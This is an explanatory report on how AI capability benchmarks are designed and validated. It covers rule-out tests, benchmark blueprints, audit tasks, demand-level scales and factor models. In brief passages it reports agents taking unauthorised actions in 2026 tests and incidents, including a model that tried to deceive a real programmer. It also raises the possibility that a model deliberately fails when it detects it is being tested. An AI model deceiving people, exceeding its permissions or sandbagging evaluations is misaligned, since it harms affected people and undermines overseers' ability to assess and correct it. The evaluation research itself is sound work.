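When a model passes a rule-out test, that test can no longer exclude the danger, but the result doesn't establish that the danger is real. The developer can run a harder test or act as though the model may be dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold that required them, but it could no longer rule this out.

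A simple calculation shows when that is reasonable. Let $p$ be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, $L$ the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and $C$ their cost. Safeguards are worth having when

$$pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If the harm would be 200 times the cost of preventing it, a developer should act once the probability of harm exceeds 0.5%. After a pass on an easy test, that probability may be far below 50% but still well above 0.5%.

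The NCSC's response to Zero Energy follows the same logic. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he urged organisations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days and to take outdated systems offline. Most of this advice would be worth following even if the models turned out to be less capable than they seem, so acting early has relatively little downside.

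Precaution is harder to justify when the safeguards have serious drawbacks. Blocking a model's answers about virology, for example, also hinders vaccine researchers. As models improve, nearly all of them will pass an easy test, so a developer who relies on it will end up restricting some models that pose no danger. Harder tests are then worth the extra effort even for a cautious developer, because they show which models need the restrictions.

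### When a failure misleads

The main objection to rule-out tests is that a model may fail for reasons other than lack of ability. Evaluators often do elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance out of it, badly or on a small budget. For much the same reason, a trained exploiter's failure to beat a game-playing agent is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on its shorter tasks to keep results comparable over time. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, but not the sixth. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt. On the ranges, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and success was still rising with the budget at that limit. A model may also fail a range because it has difficulty sustaining a plan over many steps, which better supporting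 software might correct.

Novices also differ in how well they use a model. In the biology trial, 40% of the people with language models never uploaded an image to one, although a photograph of their cells might have helped. But people who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, so more practice of the same kind might not have been enough. A model might also fail on purpose if it detected that it was being tested, and giving it more tokens would not correct for that.

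A developer should report how hard it tried to make the model succeed, and treat a failure as temporary. Mythos Preview went from failing Cooling Tower to solving it in a month, and that took only a newer version of the same model. A failure is also more reassuring when the model falls well short of finishing. Modest improvements in elicitation are unlikely to get a model from 5 of 32 steps to the end, but they might if it already completes 28.

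### Incidents outside the tests

Events in 2026 also suggest that these abilities are not limited to artificial conditions. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports on 122 runs that AISI carried out with seven models in July. AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5, which tried to deceive a real programmer, took 17 of them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents, which four AI companies disclosed between July and October. About half of the cases reached an outside party.

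Criminals are also using AI. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

These incidents are strong evidence that the agents could affect real systems, because one success is enough to show it, but much weaker evidence of how often agents would succeed against a defended network. Lists of incidents leave out most failed attempts, the victims' defences varied, and in an AI-assisted attack a person may have done the hardest part. AI companies could help by publishing how many of their agents' runs had a route to outside systems, what defences those systems had, and how many attempts failed.

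## Selecting tasks that cover the target capability

Designers decide whether a hacking test includes defenders, or a medical test includes real patients, when they plan the test. People who write school exams and hiring tests plan with a blueprint, a table showing what share of the test each kind of task will make up. AI benchmarks rarely have one, and many of their tasks come from whatever material was easy to get.

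### Drawing up a blueprint

A company that wants to know whether an AI agent can handle its employees' expense claims would start by defining the target capability and what it excludes. The target might be "deciding, without supervision, whether to pay, query or reject a claim under the company's policy", excluding fraud investigations and tax advice. Bean and colleagues put this step first in their checklist for benchmark designers, and suggest at least saying what a term excludes if people disagree about its meaning. For example, a definition of reasoning could exclude repeating memorised answers.

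Next, the company lists the kinds of claim the agent will handle and the conditions it will face. Some claims arrive with every receipt attached. In others, a receipt is missing or two documents conflict, and the agent has to ask the employee to clarify.

The list should also include anything that the test requires but the job does not. An agent that must return its decisions in a strict computer-readable format may fail on the format alone. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such skills separately and allowing retries. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, similarly repeats an easy database task three times, changing only how the agent must present its answer.

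The company then sets the share of each kind of task. It can take the shares from last year's records. The records below are invented for this example.

| Kind of claim | Complete papers | Missing or conflicting papers |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic travel | 40% | 10% |
| Foreign travel | 15% | 15% |
| Client entertainment | 10% | 10% |

A test of 200 claims would include 80 domestic claims with complete papers, 20 with incomplete ones, and so on. The company should draw the claims for each cell at random from its records, because an employee picking them by hand may choose tidy ones that are easier to grade. Suppose the agent handles 90% of complete claims correctly but only 50% of incomplete ones. Its success rate on the real mixture is 76%, so a test of only complete claims would overstate it by 14 percentage points.

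Twenty claims are too few to estimate the agent's accuracy in one cell precisely. If the agent gets ten of them right, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 30% to 70%. The company can instead test 60 claims from that cell and still give the cell a weight of 10% in the overall score.

Shares based on frequency can also leave out rare but important cases. If one claim in a thousand would cost the company a very large sum when mishandled, a random sample of 200 claims will probably include no such claim. It is better to test these cases separately and report the result beside the main score, because no reasonable weight would give them a noticeable effect on an average.

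### Having experts rate the match

Once the tasks exist, people who do the job should judge how well each one matches it. They can check whether the task makes the same demands as the job, whether the conditions are the same, and whether the grader applies the same standard of success as the company would. A task is representative only if it meets all three criteria.

In 1975 Charles Lawshe, an industrial psychologist, proposed a simple way to summarise such judgements for hiring tests. If $n$ of $N$ experts consider an item essential to the job, its content validity ratio is

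$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is 1 if all the experts consider it essential, 0 if half of them do, and −1 if none do. The company could use the same formula for each of its three questions. If eight of ten accountants think the conditions of a task match the job, the ratio is 0.6. Ten accountants answering at random would reach at least 0.6 on about 5% of tasks, so a long list of tasks needs either a larger panel or a higher cutoff.

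The experts who rate the tasks should not be the people who wrote them, and they should finish their ratings before anyone runs the agent. Otherwise a developer could decide, after seeing the results, that the tasks her agent failed were unrepresentative. A high rating only means that the experts think a task resembles their work. Accountants may rate a task highly without noticing that its grader accepts the wrong amount.

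Tasks with low ratings can stay in the benchmark. The company might keep claims in which a program plays the employee, because real employees are busy. It should then report two results, for instance 71% on 140 representative claims and 93% on 60 partly matching ones, and base any conclusions about performance on the job on the representative claims.

### How often designers do this

Bean and colleagues' review is the best evidence of how often benchmark designers follow such steps. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model removed clearly irrelevant papers, leaving 522. Then 29 experts read those, kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each benchmark.

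Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query that someone needed. About 41% used constructed tasks at least in part, and 28.5% used only constructed tasks. One of these benchmarks has a model read invented conversations and answer questions about what the speakers believe.

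The review also counts 36.9% of benchmarks as using "representative" tasks, but it uses the word more loosely than this report does. Its example is exam-style science questions, which cover only part of the work if the target capability is doing science.

The experts also recorded how designers chose their tasks. In targeted sampling, designers pick items to cover a defined range of tasks. In criterion sampling, they keep every item that meets a given criterion, and in convenience sampling, they take what is readily available.

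| Sampling method | Used at least in part | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Random | 17.1% | 7.0% |
| Convenience | 27.0% or 39.3% | 12.3% |

The paper gives two totals for the share of benchmarks that used convenience sampling. In its results section, 12.3% relied on it exclusively and "another 27.0%" in part, which adds up to 39.3%. In its recommendations, the total is 27.0%. By either figure, convenience sampling was more common than random sampling.

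Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid. This count is generous because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 32.4% compared models with people.

These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and it covers papers only through 2024, before most of the agent benchmarks that developers now use were published. A more recent audit of ten agent benchmarks by Zhu and colleagues found similar problems, but ten benchmarks are too few to show whether practice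 has improved.

### GDPval and the problem of context

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, selects its tasks by industry and occupation. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of over 14 years' experience based the tasks on real work products, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark covers the highest-earning occupations in each industry, about five per industry, and only those that people do mostly on a computer. A good score is therefore weak evidence of ability in nursing as a whole, even though the test includes care plans.

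In *GDPVAL* (2025), an expert in the field compares the model's work on each task with a professional's, without knowing which is which. The paper reports that the best model when the benchmark was released, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, had a win rate of 47.6% against the professionals. OpenAI ran the evaluation and sells some of the models it tested, but a competitor's model came first.

The blueprint covers occupations well but covers working conditions less fully. According to the business website Under30CEO, the research firm SemiAnalysis criticized GDPval because each task's prompt gives the model every detail it needs. In most jobs, finding out which details matter is a large part of the work. LLMBase notes that GDPval also allows only one attempt, so the model can't build up context over several exchanges, and that OpenAI planned more interactive versions.

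Other tests suggest this omission matters. On AA-Briefcase, where models have to search thousands of files, even the best model at launch rarely met every criterion. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that stronger models tend to miss details that someone would notice only by combining several sources. But AA-Briefcase also has longer tasks and a stricter standard, so comparing its results with GDPval's 47.6% doesn't isolate the effect of context. An evaluator could measure that effect directly by running the same tasks twice, once with the relevant files attached and once with those files hidden among a few thousand others.

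Under30CEO also reports that GDPval's human graders agreed only 71% of the time. Some disagreement is natural when two pieces of work are about equally good, but this rate means one expert's verdict on one task is weak evidence.

### GDPx and the choice of domains

In November 2026, SemiAnalysis released *GDPx*, a benchmark that lists 206 tasks by 14 specialist companies. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that choosing tasks by share of GDP is a mistake, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where very capable models are most valuable. They chose eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and trading, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance.

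The tasks address the complaint about context. Under30CEO describes one in which a model joins an invented private equity deal and has to find the facts among about 2,000 files. The default time limit is eight hours. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 12.0%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newly released GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% by late November.

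AI can probably do more than 12% or 19% of the ordinary work in these fields. Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that the best models would usually fail, so that the benchmark could still separate future models. A random sample of a lawyer's week would include plenty of easier work. The benchmark's tasks may still be a good sample of the hardest part of the week.

The score also depends heavily on weighting every domain equally. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news article, reports that every model scored zero in law and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Without those two domains, Opus 5.5's average would be 14.7%. If SemiAnalysis leaves out biology, cybersecurity and alignment, where safety classifiers block some of the work, GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first. Kan and colleagues say either ranking is defensible.

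Results for single domains are much less certain than the overall ranking. With 206 tasks in eleven domains, the average domain has about 19. A model that solved four of 19 would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 9% to 43%. According to Under30CEO, each model makes three attempts per task. This reduces the effect of luck in any one attempt but doesn't add tasks.

Tamindir adds that the 14 companies sell training data to AI developers. The companies have the expertise to write good tasks, but they gain when a benchmark shows that models are weak in the field they sell data for. Mercor has a similar interest, because it supplies experts to AI companies and runs the APEX benchmarks. This conflict of interest is a reason to have experts with nothing to sell rate a sample of the tasks, though it isn't evidence that the tasks are bad.

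### Mapping benchmarks to occupations

GDPval and GDPx reflect different views of which work a general benchmark should cover. *AI Agents for Human Work* compares benchmarks' coverage by matching their tasks to O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks and skills of each occupation. It finds that agent benchmarks concentrate on programming, while 92.4% of employment is in other work. Of the benchmarks compared, GDPval covers the most, with 47.8% of work activities and 58.5% of skills. Together, the benchmarks cover only 56.5% of activities.

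Full coverage would not make a benchmark valid, because a single easy scheduling task could count as covering scheduling even if it left out difficulties such as a colleague who never replies. Some benchmarks don't need wide coverage. A software company can use a coding benchmark that leaves out the other 92.4% of employment, provided that it doesn't call the result a measure of work in general.

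Artificial Analysis also uses O*NET to set weights. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* describes six indices for fields such as law and healthcare, each weighting skills by how often they occur in that field. This is close to a real blueprint, but it has the same weakness as the expense-claim table, because a skill that a doctor rarely needs may matter most when she does need it.

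### Audit tasks

A blueprint does not protect a test from score inflation once people start preparing for it. In 1991 Daniel Koretz and colleagues studied a large American school district that had replaced its mathematics test in the late 1980s. Third-graders' average score fell by about half a school year in the new test's first year, then returned to its old level within a few years. Koretz's team then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who scored about half a school year lower than pupils had when that test still counted. Teachers had apparently prepared pupils for whichever test was in use.

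Koretz and Sheila Barron compared gains on Kentucky's state test, which brought schools rewards or penalties, with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which did not. Between 1992 and 1996, fourth-graders' mathematics scores rose by 0.61 standard deviations on the state test and 0.17 on NAEP. For eighth-graders, the gains were 0.52 and 0.13. In both grades, the gain on NAEP was about a quarter of the gain on the state test.

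The two tests differ somewhat in content, which could explain part of the gap. Pupils may also try less hard on NAEP, but if their effort is the same every year, that lowers their scores without changing the gain.

A second test is expensive, and it may not cover quite the same subject. In 2010 Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed putting audit items into the ordinary test instead. An audit item measures the same skill as the familiar items but avoids the features that teachers have learned to expect. If every past question about right triangles had sides of 3, 4 and 5, pupils could memorise the answer, and an audit item would use other lengths. With $F$ for the average on familiar items, $A$ for the average on audit items, and subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after, the inflation is

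$$I = (F_1 - F_0) - (A_1 - A_0)$$

Suppose training raises an AI system's score from 60% to 80% on familiar tasks and from 55% to 60% on audit tasks. Of the 20 points it gained on familiar tasks, 15 did not carry over to the audit tasks. Comparing only the scores after training would give 20 points instead of 15, because it would include the 5 points by which the audit tasks were harder from the start. The estimate also needs a fair number of audit tasks. With 200 familiar tasks and 50 audit tasks, the 20-point gap after training has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points.

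Problems with known publication dates offer a simple way to audit AI systems. Roig describes an evaluation in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems from the competition site Codeforces published before September 5, 2021, but none published after that date. He also cites *GSM-Symbolic*, which turned school mathematics problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. Models' results varied when only the numbers changed, and adding one irrelevant clause lowered performance by up to 65%. Some of that drop could reflect added difficulty.

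Roig's own benchmark applies the idea to office work with files and databases. It has 19 task templates, and a program fills each with random values 30 times, for 570 tasks. Newer Llama and Qwen models did not always beat older ones on these tasks, although they usually do on standard benchmarks. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells to the businesses the benchmark is for. The models he tested are now old.

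Thirty versions of a template count as one kind of task. If a model's success rate varied between templates with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, its average over 19 templates would have a standard error of about 7 points, however many versions the program generated.

Changing the numbers in a task exposes memorised answers but not training on thousands of tasks from the same template, because the changed task still follows that template. Changing the task's requirements or starting code, as in the tests of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, is a stronger test.

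Audit tasks also have to stay secret, or developers will prepare for them too. OpenAI published 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks and could use the other 1,100 to check whether other companies' models improve faster on the public ones. This would be a weaker check on its own models, since OpenAI has access to the whole set.

### Paying for representative tasks

Realistic tasks cost far more to run than exam questions. Tamindir reports that Opus 5.5 costs an average of $51.41 per task on GDPx, so one pass through all 206 tasks costs about $10,600. Gemini 4 Carbon costs $16.29 per task. The Decoder reports that costs on AA-Briefcase range from about $0.04 per task for the cheapest model to over $31 for Claude Fable 5. Designers also have to pay for writing the tasks, having experts grade them, and replacing tasks that leak.

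A designer with a limited budget can still spend it well. Survey statisticians have a rule for dividing a sample between groups that cost different amounts. Let $W_h$ be the share of group $h$ in the blueprint, $p_h$ the success rate expected there, and $c_h$ the cost of one task. The number of tasks from each group should be in proportion to

$$\frac{W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}}{\sqrt{c_h}}$$

The rule assigns more tasks to groups that are common, cheap to test and hard to predict. For the company with the expense claims, suppose a complete claim costs $1 to run and grade, and an incomplete one costs $9 because a person has to play the employee. If the success rates are 90% and 50%, the rule splits a $400 budget into about 108 complete claims and 32 incomplete ones. The weighted result has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. Spending the whole budget on 400 complete claims would reduce the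 margin to 3 points, but would overestimate the overall success rate by 14 points.

The rule requires a rough guess at the success rates, which a small trial run can provide. It also assumes the company can grade the expensive tasks correctly. If the company can't tell whether the agent handled a disputed claim well, it would do better to spend some of the $400 on a second accountant's opinion, even if that means testing fewer claims.

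Cheap tasks remain useful during development. Developers may want to test an agent every night, and $1 claims are good enough to reveal that yesterday's change broke something. The company can save the expensive claims for the versions it might use.

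## Checking statistically what a benchmark measures

A blueprint describes what designers meant a benchmark to cover. After running systems on the benchmark, evaluators can check statistically what it measures. They can rate how much of each ability its tasks demand and find the level of demand at which systems start to fail, or look at which benchmarks' scores rise and fall together. Both approaches give evidence of what a score means, but they are much worse at detecting a score that is too high.

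### Rating what each task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, introduced ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which gives every question a level from 0 to 5+ on each of 18 scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes.

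Each scale has a rubric that describes every level and gives three examples of it. In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. To predict that Sally will look in the basket, a reader has to keep track of her false belief that the marble is still there. The puzzle might be level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

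Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, they asked five people to rate a sample and agree on a level for each question. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's levels and the agreed levels averaged 0.86 across the scales.

The next step is to give the questions to a system and plot its success rate against the demand level. The system's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Zhou and colleagues leave out questions that demand a higher level on another scale, so that other difficulties don't distort the plot. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the questions in that plot correctly. Adding many more level-5 questions would have reduced that percentage to below 40% but left its ability at 4.3, because its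 success rate at each level would not have changed.

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with four abilities, (1,2,4,2), facing a task with demands of (0,4,1,0).

| Capability | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Task's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

The system will probably fail because it lacks enough of the second capability. Its capabilities exceed the task's demands on average, but a surplus of the third can't make up for a shortfall in the second. Raising the second capability to at least 4 or giving the system an easier task would probably change the result.

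With a formula for the curve, the example also shows how a partly matching task inflates a score. Suppose the chance of success at demand $d$ for a system with ability $a$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,d-a}}$$

The slope of this curve is invented, but its shape is right and it equals one half when $d = a$. With this curve, the system has about a 12% chance of succeeding at the task. On a benchmark whose tasks have demands of (0,1,1,0), it would score about 73%. The benchmark would test the right capability at too low a level and overstate the system's success rate on the real task by 61 percentage points.

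### Sensitivity and specificity

Zhou and colleagues describe how well a benchmark's demands match its stated purpose in terms of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the extent to which the benchmark captures all the relevant aspects of what it is supposed to measure, and specificity is the extent to which it captures only those aspects. Low sensitivity means construct underrepresentation, and low specificity means the scores include construct-irrelevant variance. In medicine, the same words refer to the rates at which a test correctly identifies sick and healthy people.

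To pass, a benchmark had to include a wide range of levels on the scales it was meant to cover and place little demand on the others. Many of the 20 benchmarks failed one requirement or the other. A collection of Chinese civil service exam questions is meant to measure logical reasoning, but it also makes considerable demands on nearly every other scale. LiveBench's reasoning section, designed for logical and spatial reasoning, has a similar problem. TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA are meant to measure reasoning about time but cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so they can't distinguish between systems whose abilities lie outside it.

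Someone who wants to measure only logical reasoning has good reason to avoid the civil service questions. But an agent that handles expense claims has to read documents, do sums and notice what is missing, so a representative test of that job should require all three at once. Likewise, easy questions are a problem only if the job itself is harder.

The extra scales help detect when a task is hard or easy for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. If a test asks for ten simple additions and gives credit only when all ten are right, the task is harder but requires no more mathematical ability. Zhou and colleagues call this amalgamation, and it makes systems look less capable than they are. The researchers also rate how hard each answer is to guess. A multiple-choice question with four options is rated 75%, because a random guess fails three times in four.

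### Predicting results on new tasks

If demand levels capture what makes tasks hard, they should also predict which tasks a system will fail. For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical predictor on the demand levels and the guessing rating. They compared these predictors with a language model they trained to predict success from the question's text, and with a predictor based on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers.

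The table gives each predictor's average AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A perfect predictor scores 1. An overall benchmark score gets 0.5, no better than chance, because it predicts the same success rate for every question.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Trained language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
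| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Demand levels have the largest advantage on new benchmarks, where evaluators most need predictions. But the predictions were also less accurate there, and accuracy fell more for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study (from 0.85 to 0.71), than for GPT-4o (from 0.88 to 0.83). Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because too few questions are hard enough to challenge the best models. Newer models would fail even fewer questions, so ADeLe needs harder ones before it can predict much about current systems.

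Its estimates also depend on the benchmarks' graders. The rubrics describe what a question requires, but the system gets credit whenever the grader accepts its answer. A grader that accepts incomplete repairs would therefore inflate both the score and the estimated abilities.

Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* lists the study as published in *Nature* in April 2026. Later that year, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), a team that included several of the same researchers, adapted the method to jobs in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They profiled six AI systems on a new set of 18 capabilities, such as working memory, and surveyed 410 employees in six occupational fields. It would have been impractical for employees to rate the demands of everything they do, so the researchers asked them how important each capability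 was to their work. They then weighted each system's abilities by these ratings to estimate how well it suits a job.

This gives up the most useful feature of ADeLe. Two jobs can depend mainly on the same capability, with one requiring level 2 and the other level 4. A system with ability 2 would get the same suitability score for both, though it would probably fail at the second. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not show whether a system meets the demands of a job. They recommend using the scores to choose which applications to pilot, not to replace the pilot.

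They also discuss whether it is circular to have a language model rate the difficulty of tests for language models. The rating model only applies criteria that people wrote, which reduces the problem. The model could still underrate a difficulty that language models tend to miss, so people need to keep checking a sample of the ratings.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

ADeLe starts from a list of abilities chosen in advance. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts this with methods that discover abilities from patterns in scores. Those methods need the results of many systems on many benchmarks, but no rubrics.

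Statistical checks of what a benchmark measures rely on two ideas from psychology. A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate strongly with other measures of the same ability. It has discriminant validity if they correlate less strongly with measures of different abilities. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods.

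Suppose a squadron scores its pilots' manoeuvring and gunnery in a simulator, and an instructor also rates both skills after a flight. The correlations below are invented.

| | Manoeuvring, simulator | Manoeuvring, flight | Gunnery, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvring, flight | 0.40 | | |
| Gunnery, simulator | 0.70 | 0.20 | |
| Gunnery, flight | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The two measures of manoeuvring correlate at 0.40, as do the two measures of gunnery. This is some evidence of convergent validity, since measures that share neither a skill nor a method correlate at only 0.20. But different skills measured by the same method correlate at 0.70, so a high simulator score for manoeuvring may mean mostly that the pilot is good at using the simulator. The squadron could not have discovered this with only one method.

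### Capability labels that barely separate

Desai and colleagues adapted this approach to their 56 benchmarks and 53 models. The benchmarks don't fill a complete matrix because nobody has measured every ability by every method, so the researchers gave benchmarks with similar aims a common label, such as "reasoning" or "bias", and compared model rankings within and between labels. They excluded eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together or formatting problems distorted the rankings.

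Apart from summarisation, the capability labels were barely distinguishable, and individual answers suggested the same. Desai and colleagues used a standard statistical model that assigns each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty. If two benchmarks measure different things, giving an AI model a separate ability for each should predict its answers noticeably better than giving it one ability for both. Using separate abilities raised the AUROC by only 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, so reasoning benchmarks were no easier to distinguish from knowledge benchmarks than from each other.

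The method can detect when two benchmarks measure different abilities. Some safety benchmarks test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and others test whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. For pairs with one of each, modeling separate abilities improved the AUROC by 0.062, compared with 0.021 for pairs of the first kind and 0.010 for pairs of the second.

Benchmarks also had the simulator problem. Among benchmarks labeled as testing reasoning, comprehension or refusal, a shared scoring format predicted a higher correlation between two benchmarks' scores about twice as strongly as a shared label did. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that had to match a stored answer, and free answers graded by a language model. When Desai and colleagues combined the first two formats and compared them with the third, a shared label no longer predicted a higher correlation.

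They then examined BBQ, a benchmark for social bias that AI companies often report as their only measure of bias. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. The average difference in correlation was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A developer whose new model scores higher on BBQ may therefore have improved its reasoning without making it less biased.

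That conclusion is plausible but not certain. Bias benchmarks often agree poorly with each other, so even a sound measure of bias might correlate weakly with the rest. General ability could also raise BBQ's correlation with reasoning, and Desai and colleagues did not control for it. They reached a similar conclusion about DecodingTrust-Fair, whose rankings are closer to those on knowledge benchmarks. The evidence there is weaker because they took the idea from the same correlations they used to test it, whereas the idea about BBQ came from an earlier study.

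Low correlations between tasks with the same label don't always mean that something is wrong. Doctors assess newborn babies with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs, and these need not correlate for the total to be useful. A benchmark of office work might similarly combine scheduling with spreadsheet work. Its designers would have to justify the mixture by what the job involves, as with a blueprint, because low correlations would be little evidence of whether the mixture was right.

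### Latent factor models

With dozens of benchmarks, there are too many correlations to interpret one pair at a time. A latent factor model summarises them by assuming that a few hidden abilities, called factors, produce the scores. Kearns writes it as

$$x = Lf + e$$

where $x$ is a list of one system's scores on $p$ benchmarks and $f$ is a list of its levels on $k$ hidden abilities, with $k$ smaller than $p$. The table $L$ contains the loadings, which give the strength of the relationship between each ability and each benchmark. The errors $e$ cover everything else, such as a confusing instruction in one benchmark.

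Suppose two mathematics benchmarks have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on a mathematics factor, and a history benchmark has a loading of 0.1. A system whose mathematical ability is one standard deviation above average should score about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 standard deviations above average on the three. If the benchmarks have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. This is 0.56 for the two mathematics benchmarks and 0.08 for the first mathematics benchmark and the history benchmark. The high loadings for both mathematics benchmarks are evidence of convergent validity, and the low loading for history is evidence of discriminant validity.

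An analyst works in the opposite direction, estimating the loadings from the observed correlations. The calculation doesn't show what the factors represent, so the analyst has to interpret them and may misinterpret them. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the results of 29 language models. They called the largest "comprehension", but it had a correlation of 0.70 with model size, measured as the logarithm of the number of parameters.

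To keep size from passing for an ability in this way, Kearns builds it into the model. If system $j$ has $n_j$ parameters, its abilities are

$$f_j = w \log n_j + \varepsilon_j$$

where $w$ gives the effect of size on each ability and $\varepsilon_j$ is the part that size doesn't explain. The abilities then produce the scores as before, after an adjustment for guessing and for the limits of 0% and 100%. He fitted this to 4,395 models' results on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks. It removed the dominant factor that seemed to stand for size. It also predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fit better than an earlier method based on size and overall performance.

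Factors still depend on which systems are in the sample, so adding a new generation of models can change them. ADeLe instead estimates each system's abilities from that system's results alone, which Zhou and colleagues consider an advantage.

### When structural and predictive tests disagree

Benchmarks of paid work, such as GDPval, are useful alongside academic tests only if they add information. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether they do, using complete results for 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks from a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis. Four of the benchmarks were economic, meaning that they imitate professional work or tasks that require tools. Developers seldom publish the size of their newest models, so Zhu adjusted for release date rather than size.

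His structural test checks whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. He counted a factor as real only if it was stronger than random data of the same shape would produce. Before the adjustment for date, the first factor had a strength of 9.53, above the random threshold of 1.79, while the second had 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Only one factor exceeded its threshold after the adjustment too, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

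In his predictive test, he hid one economic benchmark and predicted its scores from the other eleven. If all the benchmarks measure one thing, the average of the other scores should predict as well as a more detailed summary. A summary with three factors did better, explaining about 81% of the variation in the hidden scores, compared with 77% for the average. It reduced mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055).

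Both results can be right, because a weak second ability may be indistinguishable from chance with only 96 configurations yet still improve predictions slightly. But the predictive result depends on the method. It held for two linear methods, which predicted best, and reversed for two methods based on decision trees. Zhu had fixed his hypotheses in advance but not the choice of method.

Even if the improvement is real, it isn't specific to the economic benchmarks. The three-factor summary improved predictions of the academic benchmarks by slightly more, and each economic benchmark was always predicted partly from the other economic benchmarks. A stricter test would hide all four at once, which Zhu did not do. His results support reporting benchmarks separately, because an overall average loses some information, but not treating the four as a measure of a distinct economic capability.

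Release date explained about half of the variation in the dominant factor. A ranking of models released in different months therefore partly reflects their age, and a buyer learns more from comparing models released around the same time.

### Why correlation can hide an overstated level

None of these correlations shows whether the scores are too high or too low. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator knows how often each of four agents succeeds at a real job.

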